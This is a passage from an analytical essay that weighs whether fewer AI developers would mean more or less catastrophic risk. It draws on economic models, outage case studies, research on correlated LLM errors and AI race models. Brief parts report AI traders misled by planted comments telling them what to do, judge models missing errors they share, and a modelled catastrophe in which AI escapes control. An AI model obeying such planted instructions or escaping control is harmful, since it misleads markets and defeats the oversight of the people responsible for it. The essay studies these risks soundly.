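Splitting one firm into n therefore multiplies expected harm by n^(1 − a). Concentration is worse only if a is greater than 1.

| Exponent a | Expected harm from ten firms, relative to one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | Any holder can cause the full disaster |
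| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Harm grows with the square root of capability |
| 1 | the same | Harm in proportion to users affected |
| 1.2 | 0.63 times | Estimate for large American banks, described below |
| 2 | 0.1 times | Harm as the square of users affected |

The first and last rows closely match the earlier results for independent failures, because the earlier models are nearly special cases of this one when failures are rare. If firms differ in size, the multiplier is the sum of their shares, each raised to the power a. This sum equals the Herfindahl index when a = 2 and the number of firms when a = 0. The index is therefore a good guide to danger only if a is near 2, and a regulator worried about weakest-link risk should count firms instead.

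Several factors could push a above 1. Some dangerous abilities may require a minimum size. Managers may lose track of what happens inside a very complex organisation. Nagaraj and Lee add that attackers prefer widely used systems when the gain from an attack grows with the number of users but the resources an attack requires do not. Other factors, such as a large firm's better security and the closer scrutiny it attracts, push a below 1. Extra resources may also bring diminishing gains in capability, in which case a firm with twice the resources is less than twice as dangerous even if harm is proportional to capability.

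In *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?* (2020), Curti, Frame and Mihov studied almost 300,000 losses from fraud, errors, misconduct and similar causes at 38 large American banking groups between 2001 and 2016. A group with 1 percent more assets had about 1.2 percent more of these losses, which gives an estimate of a = 1.2. If the same relationship held after a break-up, dividing one bank into ten equal banks would cut total losses by 37 percent.

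This is weak evidence about technological accidents, because only 0.5 percent of the money lost came from disrupted business and failed systems. About 80 percent came from failures towards clients, faulty products and improper business practices, including legal settlements. The figures also measure the banks' own losses, which may differ from the harm to others. Rapid growth may explain some of the effect. Frame, McLemore and Mihov found in *Haste Makes Waste* that growing banks had higher losses per dollar of assets, and evidence from mergers and acquisitions was consistent with this.

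Breaches of personal data are a comparison closer to technology. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, compared breaches at American-listed companies with the companies' market value. Breach frequency grew as value to the power 0.6, so a company ten times as large had about four times as many breaches. The size of the largest breaches grew as value to the power 0.66 up to a value of $10 billion, then seemed to level off.

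Multiplying breach frequency by breach size adds their exponents, which gives roughly 1.26 for companies below $10 billion and 0.6 for those above it. By this estimate, splitting a $10 billion company into ten would cut the expected number of stolen records by about 45 percent, while splitting a $100 billion company into ten would multiply it by 2.5. The calculation is rough because it uses the largest breaches to represent all breaches, although large breaches accounted for nearly all the stolen records. The levelling off also may not last. Wheatley and colleagues warn that companies such as Facebook, which then held data on 1.4 billion people, could one day suffer breaches far larger than any in their records.

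The exponent may also change as a technology comes to require fewer resources. Suppose a dangerous ability requires a third of the world's computing power. One dominant firm could develop it, but splitting that firm into ten equal firms would remove the danger because none would have enough computing power. If better methods later reduced the requirement to a twentieth, all ten could develop it, and each would be a separate source of disaster. The break-up would then have increased the risk.

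The model also holds total capability fixed, although a break-up could change it. New firms might attract investment that a monopolist would not need, and rivalry might make each firm more or less careful. If total capability grew by a factor g, the multiplier would be gᵃ × n^(1 − a). With ten firms and a = 1.2, growth of about 47 percent in total capability would cancel the benefit of splitting the original firm.

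## Evidence from shared suppliers: software failures and AI models that err together

The harm a shared supplier can do depends on who relies on it and whether its rivals would fail at the same time. Security experts argued about both in the early 2000s, when most of the world's computers ran Windows. Two large failures in 2024 show the harm such dependence can cause, and researchers have begun to measure how often AI models from different companies make the same mistakes.

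### The argument over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), the security specialist Dan Geer and six co-authors argued that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because one virus could attack most of the world's computers at once. They called this a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. Geer lost his job at the consulting company @Stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

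The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common products suffer more infections. Attackers prefer them, and an infection spreads faster when more of the computers it reaches are vulnerable. Suppose each infected computer tries to infect three others at random. If 90 percent of computers run the vulnerable product, each infected computer infects 2.7 others on average and the outbreak grows. At 30 percent, the average falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Dividing a market among three products could therefore cut the damage to less than a third. But a worm that tries thousands of addresses would spread even if only 1 percent of computers were vulnerable.

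In a 2004 column, the network specialist Scott Bradner accepted that an organisation using ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk, but he thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, qualified their case in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He pointed out that computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and settings, and that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Running two systems would also cost more and require more expertise, and an attacker might need to break only one to enter the network.

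The US Air Force faced this choice when it decided to give its desktop computers nearly identical software. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University reported on an expert workshop about the plan in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008). A single configuration, locked down by experts, protects against attacks that exploit badly chosen settings but makes attacks that exploit software flaws more damaging. Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead because the workshop's participants believed bad settings were the more common weakness, though they had no data on this.

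They also recommended artificial diversity. Windows Vista could place parts of the operating system at random positions in memory, so that an attack written for one computer would often fail on the next. One supplier could provide some of the diversity that Geer had wanted from several. However, a failed attack often crashes the program, and the randomization does not protect against a mistake that the supplier sends to every customer.

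### A faulty file at CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on Windows computers. According to the company's root-cause analysis, a new type of detection rule required 21 inputs but the program supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so when it tried to read the missing input, the whole computer crashed.

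Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because many of CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and lost about $380 million in revenue.

The same programming error at a small supplier would also have crashed its customers' computers, but CrowdStrike's popularity with large organisations increased the number and importance of the victims. If half its customers had used a competitor, about half as many computers would have crashed that day, although the competitor would have had failures on other days.

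How CrowdStrike released the file mattered at least as much as its market share. It sent the file to all its customers without trying it on a small group first. If it had started with 1 percent of customers and stopped when their computers crashed, the number of failures would have been nearer 85,000. The company later introduced staged releases. Customers' own systems also mattered. American Airlines and United lost computers too, but recovered sooner than Delta.

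### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth, told Congress that criminals entered Change's network on 12 February 2024 with stolen login details. The remote-access portal they used did not require a second form of identification. Nine days later the criminals encrypted Change's systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected the company to stop the attack from spreading.

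Hospitals whose own computers still worked could no longer send bills or check patients' insurance. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94 percent reported financial harm and 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care. The association was lobbying for government help at the time, but the disruption was clearly widespread. The criminals also stole data, and Change eventually told the government that the breach had affected about 193 million people.

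*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes common-mode failure, in which several services share a weakness, from failure that spreads through dependencies. The CrowdStrike outage was a common-mode failure because each customer had the faulty file on its own machines. Change Healthcare's customers had no such defect in their own systems, but failed because they depended on a company that had stopped working.

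The weak login let the attackers in, but the disruption was national because Change sat between so many hospitals and insurers. UnitedHealth said Change handled only about 6 percent of all American health care payments, which understates the disruption. Many customers could not switch quickly. The agency that runs Medicare had to tell its contractors to speed up the paperwork for doctors and hospitals that wanted to submit claims through another intermediary.

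The harm is harder to attribute to UnitedHealth's size. Change was already a major intermediary when UnitedHealth bought it in 2022, after a court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to block the deal. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum also ran a separate claims system that the attackers had not reached, and some of Change's customers could use it instead.

Several American organisations had outages in November 2026, but Here & Now's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) reported that nobody had found a common cause, so the outages do not add to this evidence.

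### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues warn that reliance on a few AI models could create single points of failure. The 2025 edition had described how a flaw in one widely used system might disrupt finance, health care and other sectors at once. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also raises concerns about the cloud services that many operators share.

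Having many suppliers would reduce this danger only if their models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined models' existing answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. They checked whether two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
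|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After allowing for other features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often by only about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

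Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had judged independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model to score real résumés, about 20 percent received none. For those applicants, applying to 20 employers was closer to making one attempt than 20 independent ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for loans and other opportunities.

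Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Shared judgements also did not hurt everyone. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. When all the employers used the same model, the applicants who found jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because those ranked highest received several offers and could choose. Employers did best with each company's latest model, even though these models made more similar errors than randomly selected models did.

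Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, questioned how shared errors are measured. Two models may both fail a question simply because it is hard. The researchers reanalysed the same two leaderboards, estimating the difficulty of each question and each possible answer. Once they allowed for difficulty, the apparent similarity between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

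But this method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same weakness, the method will treat the questions it affects as hard, and the results won't show that the models share it. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 57 simpler programs that predicted people's incomes. When they analysed only the 40 programs of one type, the programs seemed unrelated, but the similarity appeared as they added other types. They could not tell which explanation was right for the leading language models. Garg worked on both papers, so the disagreement is not between rival groups of researchers.

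Someone who relies on two models suffers the same harm whether the models fail together because they share a blind spot or because the task is hard. The cause matters for policy because models from any number of suppliers may fail at a hard task, while a blind spot that comes from similar training data might disappear if a company trained its model differently.

AI models that make the same errors are also less able to check each other's work. In the leaderboard data, models acting as judges overrated weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this concern to software security. An arrangement in which one model writes a program, a second defends it and a third looks for flaws is less safe than it appears if all three tend to miss the same flaw.

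### A simulated market with AI traders

Ross and colleagues studied what happens when models act on one another's results, which multiple-choice tests do not show. They used a simulated financial market in which they knew the true value of the asset being traded.

Before running the market, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, five times each. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value could explain, then compared the remaining behaviour across all 21 pairs of models. Pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability behaved more alike. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Because each model appears in six pairs, this evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

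Each simulated market ran for 100 rounds and contained copies of one AI model, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker who quoted prices. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Excess buy orders raised the price, and excess sell orders lowered it. The AI traders saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and an imperfect signal of the true value.

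As AI models replaced more of the random traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. The models' similar behaviour helped because they all tended to buy when the asset was cheap and sell when it was expensive.

Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round. When the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, the models still improved the market. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the signal overstated the true value by 25 to 30 percent and told the traders to use a lower figure. The price then became less accurate as the share of AI traders increased. With only AI traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

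| Model | Score on the general test MMLU-Pro | Remaining price error in an all-AI market, no comments | Orders that moved the price the right way, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 2.10 | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 1.69 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 72.4% | 1.33 | 68% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

In both markets, the models with higher test scores did worse. Without comments, the differences came from how large an order each model placed for a given gap between price and value. Sonnet placed the smallest orders, so it corrected mistakes more slowly. With misleading comments, all orders went the right way in the generic version, but more than half of Sonnet's went the wrong way in this version.

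Three models are too few to establish that greater ability caused the worse results, especially since the Gemini model changed between experiments. The misleading comments told the models what to do, so they tested obedience as well as judgement. Random traders could not read the comments, but human traders might have believed them too. Ross and colleagues caution that real markets have many connected assets and traders who adapt, which could make the problem larger or smaller.

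Each market in the experiment contained only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of suppliers would have been safer. This is its main limitation as evidence about concentration. According to the paper's theory, a mixture would cancel errors specific to one family but not errors that come from shared information. If so, ten AI companies whose models read the same false report could mislead a market almost as badly as one company.

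### Do large suppliers fail less often and recover faster?

Defenders of large suppliers argue that better staff and bigger budgets make up for the risk of having so many people depend on them. Schneier made a version of this argument when he wrote that experts could secure one operating system better than less skilled administrators could secure two. The data on stolen records in the previous section also partly fit this argument, since larger companies had more frequent breaches, but not in proportion to their size.

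The two failures of 2024 do not show whether large suppliers fail less often, because both are famous for their size. A fair comparison would count all failures at large and small suppliers of the same service, including small failures that never reached the news. If harm grows with the square of the number of users affected, large suppliers would have to fail much less often to make up for the greater harm of each failure.

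A supplier can correct its own mistake once for all its customers, but the repair work they face grows with their number. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after only 78 minutes. This did not restart the computers that had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The company reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

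Change recovered much more slowly. Witty told Congress that the attack had also locked Change's backup systems. Two months after the attack, its payment processing was still at only 86 percent of the earlier level. UnitedHealth was wealthy enough to lend its customers about $9 billion without interest, which helped them survive the wait. A small intermediary could not have lent that much, but far fewer hospitals would have needed loans if it had been attacked.

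### Does using several suppliers solve the problem?

A second supplier is most useful when the first stops working altogether. A hospital that had already arranged to send its claims through another intermediary could keep billing while Change Healthcare was offline. The backup must be set up in advance, must not depend on the same systems, and must have enough capacity for all the customers who switch to it at once.

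Wrong answers are harder to protect against, because a second model may give the same wrong answer. Even so, several models are probably better than several copies of one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model forecast answers to 50 questions. Their errors were so similar that the ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their prediction market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy, though the difference could be due to chance.

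Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested a mixture of suppliers by repeating a 1986 experiment. In the original, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. The new study replaced the programmers with AI coding tools using 23 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, and each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

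At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many programs made the same mistake. They calculated the circle through three points, but the instructions required the smallest circle containing those points, which can be a different circle. Changing the programming language or the supplier did not reliably remove the problem.

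Ron and colleagues then let programs vote in groups of three, trying all 17,296 possible groups. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and they conclude that voting is worthwhile. The gain looks smaller without one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Excluding it would lower that average to about 173. If failures had been independent, voting would have left fewer than one failure per million inputs.

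Voting therefore protected users from one unusually bad program but much less from the mistake that many programs shared. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, a large improvement in the worst case. A broader study by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. In that study, a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

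Extra suppliers can also add risks, as Schneier warned about mixed networks. Suppose a hospital sends all its claims data to two intermediaries, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a serious attack in a given year. The chance of losing both services falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance that thieves reach patients' data through at least one rises to almost 2 percent.

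## Whether fewer competitors would develop AI more carefully

The number of developers may also affect how carefully each one works. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If every developer fears this, all of them may take risks that none would take without rivals, so having fewer developers might reduce the danger.

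Competition can also make firms safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that pay for access to the same language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each agency bears the cost of its own chatbot's mistakes, so an agency that prevents them has lower costs and can take business from the others. As a result, the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because the agencies' fees do not give it the full benefit of a safer model.

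Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which the argument for having fewer developers is mainly about. The incentives are different for these risks. An agency with a bad chatbot loses customers to its rivals, but a catastrophe could destroy the rivals too, along with people who had no dealings with any of them.

### A race between teams that can cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed an early model of an AI race that later researchers often cite. It works as follows:

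1. Each of n teams has a level of skill, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

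A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. Enmity is 0 if the team does not mind who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

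s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

With n teams, the chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, it is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With more rivals, a team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about a disaster caused by its own AI, while the advantage of skimping on safety stays the same. Less hostility between teams also lowers the risk. If e falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five.

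Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which adding teams lowers the risk of disaster. It occurs when each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', and skill matters a great deal. Only the weaker teams then cut safety, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, their formula gives a 3.0 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. With μ at 1, the chance instead rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

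In this model, a lone team would take every precaution because it would lose from a disaster and would have no competitor to beat. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence that a real monopolist would be careful.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

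Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing to achieve AGI even though each expects that doing so would bring it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. If every firm receives more resources, AGI arrives sooner. The risk of catastrophe then falls if there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises if there are more.

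### How much danger each developer takes into account

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar argument. The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI systems more capable. Safety research continues at a steady rate, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. However, it is also exposed for longer to the danger from the systems it already has.

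A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If none occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and those that finish earlier have a better chance of winning it.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that accumulates month by month. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If all N developers took one month longer, the total hazard would fall by an amount V. If only one developer delays by a month, the hazard falls by V/N. That developer loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds, and π is the prize's share of the total value the developers could gain.

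The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the developers slow down together. The hazard then drops by the full V and no developer falls behind a rival, so the condition reduces to V ≥ r.

In the main scenario, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half when there are three developers. Three racing developers accept a month's delay only if it would reduce the hazard by about 8.3 percent, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough.

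| Developers | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

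In these results, extra developers increase the danger only by pushing one another to move faster. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given pace does not depend on the number of developers.

Removing one of three developers lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ending the race, and the two remaining developers would keep racing. A monopoly would also end the race, because with N = 1 Gan's condition becomes V ≥ r, which leads to the same pace as the common rule.

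Companies could follow a common rule without merging, but according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), people at frontier developers worry that working with competitors would attract antitrust scrutiny. To achieve the 6 percent result, the rule would also have to cut capability research to less than a hundredth of its racing level. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, only slightly lower than with two developers racing.

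### How far to trust Gan's numbers

The 75 percent for three racing developers is an input to the model. Gan took it, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that these developers spend half their computing power on capability and chose κ to match. He describes the inputs as illustrative, so the results for other numbers of developers follow from one scenario and are not forecasts.

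A less dangerous scenario weakens the argument but does not reverse it. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing developers is 25 percent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent. The racing developers then accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7 percent. That is about seven times the reduction the common rule requires, compared with 33 times in the more dangerous scenario. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the developers choose the assumed pace, so the model cannot reproduce the race.

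Gan also tries a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, as in the weakest-link calculation. In this version, each developer's incentive to hurry is strongest when there are three developers. With more than three, each may slow down because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they all have at stake. Total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five. Gan calculated this for those cases and does not claim that it always holds.

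### Publishing everything, slowing down alone and auditing safety

Complete openness would also end the race in Gan's model. If every developer published each discovery about capability immediately, all of them would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. A developer that slowed its own research would slow everyone's progress, affecting the whole industry's hazard as well as everyone's arrival date. The condition for accepting a month's delay would then be V ≥ r, as it is under the common rule.

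Actual releases fall well short of this. Companies publish after a delay, which gives them a head start, and keep some research secret. Foreign rivals can also use what these companies publish. A developer may release an open-weight model without explaining how to build the next one. The catastrophe in Gan's model is an AI that escapes control or pursues goals its developers did not intend, so his result does not cover harm that people might do with published discoveries.

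If only one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce the share of their computing power that they devote to capability from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when one firm credibly commits to safety, its rivals slow down, and every firm can end up better off.

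Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. If audits led all three developers to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra computing power from customer services. The chance of catastrophe would still fall to about 54 percent, roughly the same as if one developer were removed.

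### When two firms can watch each other

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Other leaders of American AI companies supported him, but critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down voluntarily.

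Each developer in Gan's model chooses one pace and keeps to it. Fudenberg and Koh instead let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. If either firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. In the simplest version of the model, the disaster then arrives at a constant rate λ. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate β.

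| Disaster rate λ | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not permanent racing |

If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. When λ is below this amount, the extra profit is worth the risk to them. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. When λ is between these two amounts, both firms would therefore prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to do so alone. For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, this range runs from 0.5 to 1.

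Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best models until release may build a large lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, the firms can keep pace with safety only if the rival notices soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, finding that teams in their model take more risks when they know one another's skill. The results probably differ because their teams choose a level of safety only once. A team that learns it has a close rival can cut its own safety, but it cannot promise to stay careful for as long as the rival does. Frontier developers make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's account seems to fit them better. However, it covers only two firms and does not show how much harder restraint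 would be with five.

### What people do in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points, whatever the other player did.

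The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

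The data did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the same round.

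The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

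Every player had one rival, so the experiment cannot show whether fewer competitors would be safer. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, while a real catastrophe would hurt others too.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues varied the number of players in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), using AI models in place of people. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings, so these results are poor evidence about how companies behave.

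### What a monopolist might get wrong

A monopolist has no race to win, but it may still release a dangerous product too early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare a single firm's best release date with society's. The two match only if

harm to others ÷ the firm's liability = consumers' benefit ÷ the firm's profit

Harm to others here means the damage the firm does not pay for. Suppose a firm would pay for a tenth of the damage from a disaster, and consumers would gain twice as much as the firm. The left side is then 9 and the right side is 2, so the firm has too little reason to wait. Gan's monopolist has a similar fault because it cares about losing its own business but not about anyone else's losses.

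Choi and colleagues also study two firms that can release a product immediately or test it first. An early release wins more of the market, so both may release too soon. This is more likely if their technologies are similar, because a firm that expects both products to be safe also expects to face an established rival if it waits. But if testing reveals little, each firm may wait for the other to release first and show whether the technology is safe. Both may then wait longer than is best for them jointly.

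A monopolist cannot learn from a rival's release in this way, and it has no competitors with a reason to look for faults in its products. If all the travel agencies in Tsoy's model merged, they could no longer win business from one another by improving their chatbots, so they would probably spend less on preventing ordinary mistakes. Concentration could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe while making everyday failures more common.

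These results depend on the kind of harm. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further damage. Learning from a rival's release is useful under that assumption, but it would not help if the first release caused an irreversible catastrophe.

### Rivals in other countries

Even if all the American developers merged, Chinese rivals would be only months behind. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes the United States and China as speeding up investment in AGI even as they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe.

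Governments may also accept more danger than companies would. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A race between two countries would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for them to cooperate on it. A national monopoly might increase the danger if its government used it to try to win the race, or reduce the danger if two governments could reach an agreement more easily than many companies could.

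States may also have reason not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing whether to race or pause. In the model, the winner may lose more from an uncontrolled superintelligence than it gains by winning, so self-interest could lead countries to support a moratorium. But a government that thought the danger was small would still have a reason to race, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do when the disaster rate is low.

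## Dual-use capability: keeping it with a few or letting it spread

Once a developer has a new capability, someone must decide who else may use it. The choice is hardest for dual-use technology, because the same system can protect people or harm them. The weakest-link calculation favours keeping the number of holders small, because each extra holder is another possible source of disaster. But it assumes that someone can control that number, and that no holder uses the capability to protect others.

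The argument for few holders has three premises:

1. Some capabilities let one person or a small group harm very large numbers of people.
2. The more people hold such a capability, the more misuse there will be.
3. Those who have it first can keep it from others for long enough to matter.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) propose that developers offer dangerous capabilities only through online services they control, after checking who each customer is. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would first have to show that the risk of catastrophe was minimal. They also warn that a government frightened of misuse might restrict AI to a trusted minority, which could then use it to stay in power. They would make developers legally liable for harm, and they suggest that general-purpose AI may eventually need public control.

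### Who could use the strongest hacking models in 2026

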